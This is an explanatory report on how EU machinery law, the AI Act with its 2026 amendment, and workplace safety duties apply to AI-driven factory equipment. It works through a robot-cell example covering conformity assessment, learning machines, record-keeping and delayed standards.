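# AI in Manufacturing Safety: How Machinery Rules, AI Rules and Worker-Safety Duties Fit Together

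## Three bodies of law that apply to AI in a factory

AI in manufacturing safety concerns the rules and engineering practices that protect workers from industrial equipment that artificial intelligence controls or helps people run. In the European Union, three bodies of law apply to this equipment. Product law governs the design and sale of the machine, AI law governs the AI systems inside or alongside it, and workplace safety law governs the employer who puts people to work next to it. Each binds different people, but all three can apply to the same piece of software.

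For example, a robot cell in a metalworking plant might have an arm that lifts castings out of a bin and loads them into a milling machine. A vision model, trained on example images rather than programmed with hand-written rules, finds each casting and gives the gripper its position. A second camera, also running a trained model, monitors the floor and slows or stops the arm when someone approaches. An AI assistant on a tablet beside the cell suggests settings and maintenance dates. A worker swaps bins and clears jams several times an hour, and several firms may have duties for that worker's safety.

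### Who owes what to the worker

The manufacturer's duties apply first. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) on 20 January 2027. It defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a machine, or has one designed or made, and markets it under their own name. Anyone who builds a machine for their own use also counts.

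The manufacturer of a robot cell is normally the integrator, the firm that joins the arm, cameras and conveyor into a working cell, and this is often not the company that made the arm. The integrator has this role because machines that somebody arranges and controls to work as a whole count as one machine. A bare arm with no gripper and no task will usually be "partly completed machinery", which its maker supplies with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. A company that later makes a "substantial modification" to the cell (broadly, an unplanned change that adds risk and calls for certain new safeguards) takes over the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects.

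The EU's general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), uses different terms, "provider" and "deployer". *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A deployer uses the system at work, and in a factory the deployer is usually the employer. The roles can shift here too. *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 25 of the Act as it stood in July 2026, under which a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a "high-risk" AI system, the Act's strictest class of permitted system.

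In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the 2026 amendment, took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and required the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Older explanations, which say that a machine's manufacturer must comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules directly, predate this change. The roles defined in the AI Act still matter elsewhere in the factory, which may well use software to manage workers. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists such tools among the high-risk uses.

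The employer's duties come from a separate body of law, the national laws that implement the EU's workplace directives. Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation leaves member states free to set rules that protect people who install or use machines, as long as those rules do not permit alterations incompatible with the Regulation. The national laws oblige the employer to assess the risks of the work as people actually do it. The employer is therefore responsible for the risks of putting a machine in a badly planned aisle, even if the manufacturer did everything right.

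A company that builds its own cell, trains its own vision model and staffs the line is the manufacturer, provider, deployer and employer at once, so it cannot blame a supplier for anything missing from the file.

### How EU product law works

EU product law sets the goals of safe design and leaves most of the engineering detail to technical standards. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, describes the Machinery Regulation this way and adds that it binds manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, unlike the old Directive, which took effect through national laws.

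The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, it must set the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury, decide whether the risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. It repeats this process until the result is acceptable. The limits must include reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". An obvious example is a worker who leans into the cell to free a stuck casting without stopping the arm.

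Section 1.1.2(b) of the same annex fixes the order in which the manufacturer must choose its remedies:

1. Eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk through the design itself.
2. Take protective measures against the risks that remain.
3. Inform users of what is still left, and state any need for training or personal protective equipment.

In the robot cell, the first step might be to lay out the cell so that bins are changed outside the arm's reach, or to use an arm too light and slow to injure anyone. Fences, interlocked gates and the person-detecting camera belong to the second step. Warning signs and training belong to the third, and a manufacturer may not use them to avoid the cost of a fence. The emergency stop button does not change this order, because under the Regulation it must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

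This ranking is important for human oversight, the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. If the only safeguard is an instruction to watch the robot and intervene, the design relies on the last and weakest step. The Regulation's ergonomic rules also discourage such a design, listing "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" among the principles of good design.

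The risk assessment also determines which of the essential requirements, the mandatory health and safety requirements in Annex III, apply. They cover matters such as control systems, stopping, moving parts and instructions, and most apply only where the corresponding hazard exists. The requirements set objectives, and if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet them all in full, the design must come as close as possible.

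Harmonised standards turn the objectives into something an engineer can test. European standards bodies write them, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. If a machine follows such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the essential requirements the standard covers, but only those. This is called the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers can prove safety in another way, but this usually takes more work.

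Standards for AI are mostly missing. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, record that in April 2026 the first decision citing standards under the new Regulation was still to come. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI existed yet under the Regulation, but that the essential requirements still apply in full. For the AI Act, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The official guide to the Machinery Regulation offers little help so far. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an Austrian-German consultancy's running account, the expert group approved four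 chapters on 5 November 2026, but the drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

Next comes conformity assessment, the procedure by which the manufacturer demonstrates that the machine meets the requirements. Who carries it out depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation:

- For a machine that Annex I does not list, the manufacturer does the assessment itself.
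- For the categories in Part B, which include presses with manual loading and devices that detect people, it may do so only if it has followed harmonised standards (or common specifications, the Commission's stopgap substitute) that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale.
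- For the categories in Part A, a notified body is compulsory.

Part A includes safety functions that rely on certain kinds of machine learning. When such a system is embedded in a machine, only the embedded system goes through the notified body's procedure, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The manufacturer can still do its own assessment of the arm, the gripper and the fence.

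The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets EU requirements, although many buyers mistake it for an official approval. By drawing up the declaration, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters "CE". The manufacturer must also keep a technical file available to the authorities for at least ten years. If the authorities need source code or programming logic to check compliance and give reasons for the request, the manufacturer must hand over any that the file contains.

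Public authorities mostly get involved after the sale, through market surveillance. A national authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk evaluates the product and can require corrections. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict the product's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also order action, including a recall, against a machine that meets every essential requirement but still proves dangerous.

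### AI that protects, AI that controls and AI that advises

The robot cell contains three kinds of AI. The legal treatment of each depends on what it does, and hardly at all on how capable the model is.

The floor camera performs a safety function, which the Machinery Regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost the same example, in which computer vision detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or a speed reduction to prevent injury. The test is the system's purpose, as shown by the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so the supplier has considerable control over the answer.

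The model that guides the gripper controls production and is meant to pick castings quickly. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, systems meant solely for optimisation or automation do not perform a safety function. The model may still be a safety component under the AI Act, because the Act defines that term differently from the Machinery Regulation. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must fulfil a safety function, its maker must sell it independently, and the machine must be able to run without it. The AI Act's definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, and the amendment reworded the definition but did not narrow it on this point.

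The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026, before the amendment, but their explanation of this second route still fits the new wording. They give the example of a household gas appliance in which AI tunes the combustion to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. An AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill. The European Commission counts missed detections, gradual drift and late outputs as failures, and it requires the danger to be real in the context of the product, not just theoretical.

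By this reasoning, whether the gripper model is a safety component under the AI Act depends on the rest of the cell. If a fence and an independent speed limiter contain the arm whatever position the model supplies, a bad output ruins a casting. If only the model's accuracy protects the worker from the arm, the same error can break a wrist, and the model is very likely a safety component. The supplier cannot change that by calling the product a productivity tool, because the evidence here is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it fails.

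The tablet assistant only advises. It is still an AI system in law, because the AI Act's definition covers recommendations as well as decisions, but user assistance alone is not a safety function. The European Commission's list of preventive safety functions does include detecting worn parts where neglect could injure someone. That covers a tool whose supplier intends it to warn of a worn brake, even though a human reads the warning and makes the repair, but not an assistant that suggests a faster milling speed. If the employer bought a general-purpose assistant separately and it was never part of the machine, machinery law has little bearing on it and the employer's own duties matter most.

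A system can also move from one kind to another without any change to its code. If the plant takes down part of the fence because it has noticed that the gripper model reliably recognises people, the model changes from a production tool into a protective device that nobody designed or assessed as one.

### When the rules apply

The dates below come from the Machinery Regulation and the 2026 amendment. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, while Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential requirements.

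| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of Directive 2006/42/EC |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for the uses in its Annex III, such as certain tools for managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products; for machinery only a few of the Act's articles apply directly |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must add by delegated act (a law that fills in or amends set parts of a regulation) |

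The old Directive governs new machines until 20 January 2027. After that, dealers may keep selling machines that lawfully reached the market under it. A robot cell that reaches the market in spring 2027 must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including those on learning systems, but its manufacturer may not have to meet the additional AI requirements until more than a year later.

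## The EU Machinery Regulation: rules for machines that learn

The rules relevant to machine learning are spread across the European Union's Machinery Regulation. They appear in a paragraph on risk assessment, parts of the requirements on control systems and ergonomics, two items in the list of contents for the technical file, and two entries in Annex I that make a notified body compulsory. Many of these rules apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase that the Regulation does not define.

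The phrase clearly includes a machine that keeps learning at the customer's plant. The robot cell would be an example if its gripper model adjusted its movements there after every failed pick. Experts disagree about whether the phrase also includes a model that stops learning before the manufacturer sells the machine.

### Limits on what a machine may learn

Under Part B of Annex III, the integrator's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise after delivery from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as the integrator can foresee them at the time of sale. The gripper model might learn faster approach paths, new grip angles or a different route from the bin to the milling machine. If a wide swing over the aisle would save half a second per casting, the integrator should expect the model to learn it, even though no arm moves that way when it leaves the workshop.

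Nobody can foresee everything a model may learn, so section 1.2.1 of the annex, on control systems, adds limits that hold in any case:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes changes during a learning phase.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

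The movement space is the easier part of the first limit to enforce, because an engineer can do it outside the model, for example with a separate controller that cuts power when the arm leaves a set volume. The task is harder to define. If the arm learns to free a jammed casting by nudging it with the gripper, that may or may not count as "loading castings", depending on how the integrator described the task. A broad description makes this rule easier to satisfy, but the risk assessment then has to cover more.

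The rule on changed settings applies to every control system, whether or not it learns. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and the machine may learn and adapt as long as the change could not lead to a hazardous situation. The rule also covers changes made by operators, so the integrator must consider a shift leader who raises the arm's speed limit to catch up on a late order. The design has to block that change, and a warning in the manual is not enough.

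These limits are workable for the gripper model, but they leave very little room for the floor camera, which protects people, to learn in use. Any update that makes the camera slightly worse at recognising a crouching worker could create a hazard, and the manufacturer would have to rule this out in advance for updates that nobody has seen yet. Camera makers therefore have a strong reason to freeze the model before sale.

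The duty to keep the machine correctable is the closest the Regulation comes to a human oversight rule written for learning machines. It is brief and does not specify who makes the correction, how fast, or from where, so a technician who remotely restores last month's version of the model might satisfy it. The machine must allow correction, but nobody is required to monitor it under this duty.

Section 1.2.1 also requires, for all machines, that errors in the logic of a control system do not lead to hazardous situations. Programmers can find and fix the faulty line of code in conventional software, but a trained model that overlooks a person may contain no such line, and debugging will not eliminate its misses. The manufacturer therefore has to design the rest of the cell on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong. Under section 1.1.2, users must also be able to test the safety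 functions, where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment and, where appropriate, the test procedures they need to do so.

### Communication and stress

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, adds two requirements for self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, they should respond to people appropriately, for example with words, gestures or facial expressions, and tell operators in a comprehensible way what they are going to do "and why".

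It is easy to show what the arm will do next. A lamp can change colour before the arm moves to another bin, or a projector can mark its path on the floor. Explaining why is harder, because a neural network does not produce a reason that an operator could use. An integrator can sensibly report the cause at the level of the task ("bin 1 empty, moving to bin 2") without explaining the model's inner workings. The regulation's wording does not require more detail, and a worker with a hand near the bin would have no time to read it.

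This principle is weaker than the limits in section 1.2.1. The manufacturer must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, but only has to take this and the other listed principles into account when doing so. Under a related principle, the manufacturer should adapt the interface to the operators' foreseeable characteristics. In a plant with many temporary workers, that could mean using symbols in place of long messages.

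Section 1.3.7, on moving parts, also covers stress. The manufacturer's measures against dangerous contact and against psychological stress from interacting with the machine must suit the way people and the machine share the space. The section distinguishes coexistence without direct collaboration from interaction. In the robot cell, the worker who walks past the arm is in the first situation, and the worker who swaps its bins is closer to the second. A learning arm may cause stress because it no longer moves as it did last week, even if every movement is safe. The Regulation sets no measure or threshold for stress, so the manufacturer's best evidence is probably a record of trials with real operators and the changes that followed.

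### Records and the technical file

The Regulation requires several kinds of record, which differ in the machines they cover and in how long they must last.

| Record | Which machines | How long | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of interventions and of safety-software versions uploaded after sale (section 1.2.1) | All | Five years after the upload | Only to show conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request |
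| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems (section 1.2.1) | Self-evolving machines designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection | Only to show conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request |
| Evidence of interventions in the software and of changes to it or to its configuration (section 1.1.9) | All | No period given | None given |
| Technical file (Article 10 and Annex IV) | All | At least ten years after the machine is first sold or used | Available to market surveillance authorities |

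The first two records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms with Annex III, and only when a competent national authority gives reasons for asking. The Machinery Regulation gives no right to see them to an employer who wants to study near misses or a worker who has been hurt, so both have to rely on other law. The word "exclusively" also leaves it unclear how the manufacturer may use the data. It may mean only that the duty to record goes no further than this purpose, or it may forbid other uses, such as improving the model.

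The Regulation also does not say who must keep the one-year record. The control system must make the recording possible and the data must be kept for a year, but the controller is normally in the employer's plant, so the contract for the cell should settle who backs up the data and who responds to the authority. The Regulation does not define a decision either. If each frame counts as one, a camera running continuously at 30 frames a second would generate nearly a billion a year. A log of only the moments when the system slowed or stopped the arm would omit the failures that matter most, when a person was there and the system did nothing.

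The five-year period runs from the upload of a software version, and each upload starts a new period. If a technician intervenes without uploading anything, the wording does not make clear when the period starts.

Section 1.1.9, "protection against corruption", covers tampering and accidental damage to software and data. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately. For a learning system, this presumably includes the file of trained parameters, since replacing it changes the machine's behaviour without changing any code. The machine must also be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely. It must collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not. Unlike the other two logging duties, this one does not limit who may use the evidence or why.

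The technical file is the manufacturer's own account of why the machine is safe. Annex IV lists what goes into it, beginning with a description of the machine and its intended use, the risk assessment, drawings, test reports and the standards applied. For AI, two further items matter:

- The source code or programming logic of the safety-related software, where authorities need it to check compliance.
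- A description, where appropriate, of the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations, and of its data, development, testing and validation. This applies to sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data.

An inspector will usually learn more about a trained model from the second item. The Regulation defines source code as the installed version of the software in a programming language that people can understand. Trained parameters are millions of numbers that nobody can read like code, and the readable code around them may be much the same in a good detector and a bad one. To judge a person-detecting model, an inspector needs to know which images the developers trained and tested it on, how often it missed someone, and in what conditions. The second item applies whether or not the model is "self-evolving", because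 it depends on the use of sensor data.

The manufacturer must keep the file for ten years from the first sale or use of the machine, and later updates do not extend that period. But machines often stay in service for 20 years or more. If the manufacturer uploads new safety software in year nine, it must keep the log of that upload until year 14, four years after it may lawfully discard the file that explains the original design. A careful manufacturer will keep both for as long as it supports the machine.

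### When a notified body is compulsory

Part A of Annex I lists products that a notified body must assess, and two of its entries cover machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. An example is a learning camera that a supplier sells separately to many integrators. Point 6 covers machines in which the manufacturer has embedded such a system without selling it separately, and this entry applies only to the embedded system.

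The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines the product type, and the manufacturer then makes sure production matches the approved type. In the second, the notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's full quality system. In the third, the notified body checks a single unit, which suits an integrator who builds one cell for one customer.

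Under Article 6 of the Regulation, a category in Part A must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one of four further conditions. Two of these fit machine learning well: a lack of harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements, and uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. The other two concern repeated serious accidents and repeated misuse of standards.

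The European Commission can move a category between the two parts of the list or remove it. According to the European Commission's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), updates are based on accident data that member states had to submit by 20 July 2025, and the Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes. The work has run late. *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting* (2025), by the European construction equipment makers' association CECE, reported that data from nine member states was still missing. In April 2026, analysts were still turning the legal criteria into measurable indicators, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026). Accident statistics are unlikely to show much about learned safety functions anyway, because the technology is new and the records rarely include that detail.

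Conventional devices that detect people, such as light curtains and laser scanners, are listed in Part B, point 15. Their manufacturers may assess conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, which now include protection against corruption. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes for 27 April, records that Part B products with digital elements may need a notified body if no suitable standard covers those elements. A laser scanner with no machine learning could therefore need assessment by a notified body in 2027 because a cybersecurity standard is missing.

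Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old Directive stay valid until they expire but do not cover the new requirements. According to the minutes, a supplementary certificate covering only cybersecurity, AI safety or both can fill the gap.

### Does "self-evolving" include a model fixed before sale?

The maker of the floor camera might train its model in a laboratory, test it, freeze it and ship the same version to every customer, so that the camera learns nothing in the plant. On a narrow reading, points 5 and 6 would not apply, because the camera's behaviour does not evolve. On a broad reading they would, because that behaviour came from a learning process and not from rules a programmer wrote.

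The wording gives the narrow reading some support. If every product of machine learning were self-evolving, the legislators could have left out "self-evolving" and listed safety components that use machine learning. The paragraph on risk assessment deals with hazards that arise after sale as the machine's behaviour evolves, and section 1.2.1 mentions the machine's own learning phase. Both passages make most sense for a machine that keeps changing.

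The main argument for the broad reading is the purpose of Part A. Categories are placed there because standards are missing and methods of risk assessment are uncertain, and these reasons apply to a fixed neural network almost as much as to one that is still learning. Nobody can tell from examining either kind of model when it will fail. The narrow reading would also mean that points 5 and 6 covered few products that anyone could lawfully sell, because section 1.2.1 permits few safety functions that learn in use. Supporters of the narrow reading can answer that some adaptation remains lawful, such as a camera that adjusts itself to changing light within limits its maker has tested.

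The answer matters more for some products than for others. A camera that a supplier sells separately has to go to a notified body on either reading, at least for now. Even on the narrow reading, it is a device that detects people and so falls under Part B. Its maker could then avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, and EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that there were none on AI under the Regulation.

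If an integrator instead builds the same model into a cell and never sells it separately, the broad reading of point 6 requires a notified body to assess the embedded system. On the narrow reading, the integrator may be able to assess the whole cell itself, because Part B lists devices as products and a built-in function may not count as a product. The same doubt applies to learned safety functions that don't detect people, such as a model that stops a spindle when vibration suggests the tool is about to shatter.

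The reading also affects which design requirements apply. The one-year record of safety-related decisions, the limit on task and movement space, and the duty to keep the machine correctable apply only to self-evolving machines. The ban on dangerous changes of settings, the five-year log, and the description of data in the technical file apply under either reading. A manufacturer in doubt can design for the broad reading at moderate cost, since most of its requirements are good practice for any learned safety function.

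The Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the matter, but it is still being drafted. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish the guide by January 2027 at the latest. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" in the subgroup on AI-powered safety functions. The subgroup's leader had written a basic proposal for members to comment on, and planned further meetings for June and July to review the comments and prepare a final draft. The expert group must then approve the text in writing, chapter by chapter if necessary, before the Commission publishes it.

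The expert group had tentatively scheduled an online meeting for 22 October 2026. The group publishes its minutes slowly (the draft for the April meeting is dated 23 June), so minutes of an October meeting may not appear before the end of the year.

Even a finished guide would not be legally binding. The Commission confirmed this at the April meeting, and in a discussion of seat belts some member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text. A manufacturer who relied on a narrow reading in the guide could still lose in court after an accident.

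### The request for a delay

Uncertainty about the phrase was one of the main reasons part of the industry asked for more time. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* describes a position paper by four European associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment. The associations wanted the Commission to postpone points 5 and 6 of Annex I until at least 24 months after the official guide's interpretation was complete. They argued that without a settled meaning, companies could not choose a safety architecture or design their software with confidence. They asked for a shorter delay for the cybersecurity requirements, to 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, applies in full.

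The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both requests in November 2025. It argued that a delay would increase uncertainty and lead to more non-compliant machines, and that legislators had good reason to treat machines with AI in a safety function as high-risk. On cybersecurity, it pointed out that the dangers of remote access to machines had been known for years, and doubted that companies that had done nothing so far would use extra time well.

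It also answered the claim that nobody could carry out the assessments. Notified bodies can obtain accreditation for AI without harmonised standards. Where there are none, the accreditation process reviews whether their procedures match the state of the art and whether their staff are competent, and it includes demonstrations on test models. This is a good reply, but it does less to answer the complaint about scope, because a company may still not know whether it has to go to a notified body. The ETUC's own description of the category, machinery that uses AI in a safety function, would include fixed models, but the Regulation's wording is more complicated.

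In early 2026 the associations issued a new version of their paper that dropped the request on AI. IBF Solutions dates the change to February in one place and March in another. It reports that the associations gave no reasons, but suggests they may have wanted to improve their chances on cybersecurity. In the new version, the associations put the cybersecurity burden at more than one million euros per platform architecture, with extra costs of up to five million euros for certain manufacturers.

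The associations did not get the cybersecurity delay either. At the April meeting, the Commission said it did not expect one, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case the standards came late. The European Union's 2026 amendment instructs the Commission to add further AI requirements by delegated act, but it did not change Annex I or the starting date of the existing requirements. Points 5 and 6 therefore apply from 20 January 2027.

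Companies that break the rules face national penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements. Member states had to notify the Commission of their penalties by 20 October 2026.

### Standards at the end of 2026

On 20 January 2025, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for standards to support the new Regulation. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) sets out the scope of the request. Most of the work is checking old standards. About 800 harmonised standards existed under the Directive, and by April 2026 reviewers had nearly finished comparing some 670 of them with the new requirements. Where an old standard does not cover a new requirement, such as one on AI, the Commission intends to add a restriction when it cites the standard again.

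A company that follows a restricted standard for its type of machine will still benefit from the presumption of conformity, except for the learned part. It must show in the technical file that the learned part complies. Under the 2026 amendment, high-risk AI systems that follow standards cited under the AI Act will also benefit from the presumption until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, but this helps only once the AI Act standards are available.

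The first citation of a standard under the new Regulation has taken longer than planned. In November 2025 the Commission was aiming for 2026, and in April 2026 it called the decision a priority. Intertek's *Why does presumption of conformity matter* (2026), an article by a testing company, still described the citations as a future step in August. On 4 September the Commission adopted Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015, but this cited machinery standards under the old Directive. The delay affects more than AI developers, because every manufacturer of a Part B machine needs a cited standard to avoid assessment by a notified body.

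Intertek also notes that most existing standards do not address protection against corruption. A new standard, EN 50742, is meant to fill that gap. Of the new standards that bear on learning machines, it is the closest to completion. *Safety of machinery*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the standard as covering accidental and intentional corruption that results in hazardous situations. In April 2026 the standards bodies were aiming to publish it in October, but on 5 October the final draft was still with the national bodies for the last vote, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. After publication, the standard will not give any presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

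The draft starts from the safety functions that the manufacturer has already identified and sets out a way to protect them:

1. Identify the software, data, connections and interfaces whose corruption would affect safety.
2. Analyse how an attacker or an accident could reach them, and how likely this is.
3. Weigh the likelihood against the possible injury, and assign each safety function a security level from 0, for a fully isolated network, to 3.

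A manufacturer that already follows IEC 62443, a series of industrial cybersecurity standards, may use that instead. If the safety control system detects that someone has altered its data, the machine must go into a safe state.

The draft also adds some of the detail missing from section 1.1.9 of the Regulation. Logs must be legible and accessible, and the documentation must explain how to retrieve and interpret them. If a manufacturer uses a binary format, it must describe the format well enough for a third party to write a converter. An inspector could then read the log even after the supplier has gone out of business, which is not true of many proprietary formats. Where digital recording is not reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal is enough.

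EN 50742 can help show that the model in the camera is the one its maker approved, but it does not make that model reliable. The standard does not help if the model overlooks a worker in a dark jacket when there has been no tampering and no data is damaged.

Another standard, ISO 12100, may cause trouble for manufacturers who want to replace fences with cameras. This basic standard on risk assessment for machinery is under revision, and at the April meeting France argued that the draft conflicts with the Regulation. France said the Regulation requires physical barriers against certain mechanical hazards, while the draft would allow alternatives where guards are not practical. Some participants objected that guards should not be the only acceptable solution, but the meeting agreed that the draft should align better with the Regulation.

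The Commission also wants to change the system that produces these standards. In April 2026 it was preparing a European Product Act, which would revise the general framework for EU product law and the rules on market surveillance and standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* reported on 7 October 2026 that the Commission had proposed a faster standardisation system with more representation for smaller companies. Parliament and Council still have to agree on any new law, so these plans will not supply the standards that manufacturers need by 20 January 2027.

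## The EU AI Act and the 2026 amendment that took machinery out of its high-risk rules

The AI Act has its own test for which AI systems in a product are high-risk. Since July 2026, that test has been almost the only part of the Act's high-risk rules that applies directly to machinery. The duties that come with high-risk status still matter to machine builders, because the European Commission must now write them into the Machinery Regulation.

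### The two-part test

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page of its online edition of the Act, sets out two conditions for AI connected with a regulated product. The AI is high-risk only if it meets both:

1. It is meant to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product.
2. The product law requires a third party to assess that product before sale.

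It makes no difference whether the supplier sells the AI separately or inside the product.

The second condition excludes a lot of machinery, because manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The difficult cases are the machines in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I. Their makers can avoid a notified body by following suitable harmonised standards, so it is unclear whether the law "requires" outside assessment. The Commission interprets this condition broadly in its draft guidelines, which cover more AI systems than businesses may have assumed, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

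The 2026 amendment supports the broad reading. Under the new Article 43(3), the maker of a product that contains high-risk AI may still self-assess, but only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. That rule would be pointless if being able to self-assess already took a product out of the high-risk class.

Applied to the robot cell, the test gives these results:

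| AI system | Safety component under the AI Act? | Outside assessment required? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor camera, sold separately | Yes | Yes, or avoidable only through standards | Yes, on the broad reading |
| Same model, built into the cell by the integrator | Yes | Only if the model counts as "self-evolving" | Depends on that dispute |
| Gripper model, with the arm safely fenced in | No | No | No |
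| Gripper model whose errors could injure someone | Yes | Not for an ordinary robot cell | Probably not |
| Assistant on the tablet | No | No | No |

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess machine learning that ensures a safety function, but the gripper model in the fourth result only moves castings. Although its errors may break a worker's wrist, no rule requires an outside assessment of the cell for that reason. If a similar model controlled a manually loaded press, it would probably be high-risk, because Part B covers such presses whether or not they contain AI. The Machinery Regulation still requires the integrator to make the robot cell safe, however the AI Act classifies the model.

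### What counts as a safety component

The original AI Act of 2024 defined a safety component as one that either fulfilled a safety function or endangered the health and safety of people or property if it failed or malfunctioned. The Act did not define "safety function", so the makers of many production tools could not tell whether their tools met the first condition.

The European Union's 2026 amendment kept both alternatives and explained the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Recital 7 adds that the provider determines this purpose. The recital excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience, or non-safety aspects of quality control.

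The binding text is narrower than the general exemption a supplier of production software might read into recital 7. The recital's list explains only the first alternative, and EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, not to override them. A new Article 6(1a) makes a similar exclusion binding, but Article 6(1b) takes precedence over it and defines any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component.

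For example, a plant might use a vision model to grade castings by surface finish. This is ordinary quality control, and a mistake could leave a customer dissatisfied. If the plant also relies on the model to keep cracked castings out of a fast-turning lathe, a casting with a missed crack could break and throw metal at the operator. The supplier cannot rely on the exclusion for that use, however it markets the product.

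The exclusion does seem to change the result when only property is at risk. An optimisation model that could wreck a spindle but not hurt anyone fits the second half of the definition. Article 6(1a) excludes it, and Article 6(1b) brings back only systems that endanger "health and safety".

### What high-risk status demands

A provider's first duty is to manage risk for as long as the system exists. The European Commission's *Article 9* ranks the remedies much as the Machinery Regulation does, but it goes further on testing. Before sale, the provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" and then test the system against them. The maker of the floor camera would have to choose an acceptable rate of missed people before seeing the results, because the Act does not set one.

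Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test the model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where the system will be used. Pictures of people walking upright through a bright warehouse are poor training data for a foundry, where workers crouch behind bins in dusty air. The provider must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, such as a lower detection rate for people in wheelchairs.

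Before the system is sold, the provider must prepare technical documentation showing how it meets the requirements (Article 11). Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

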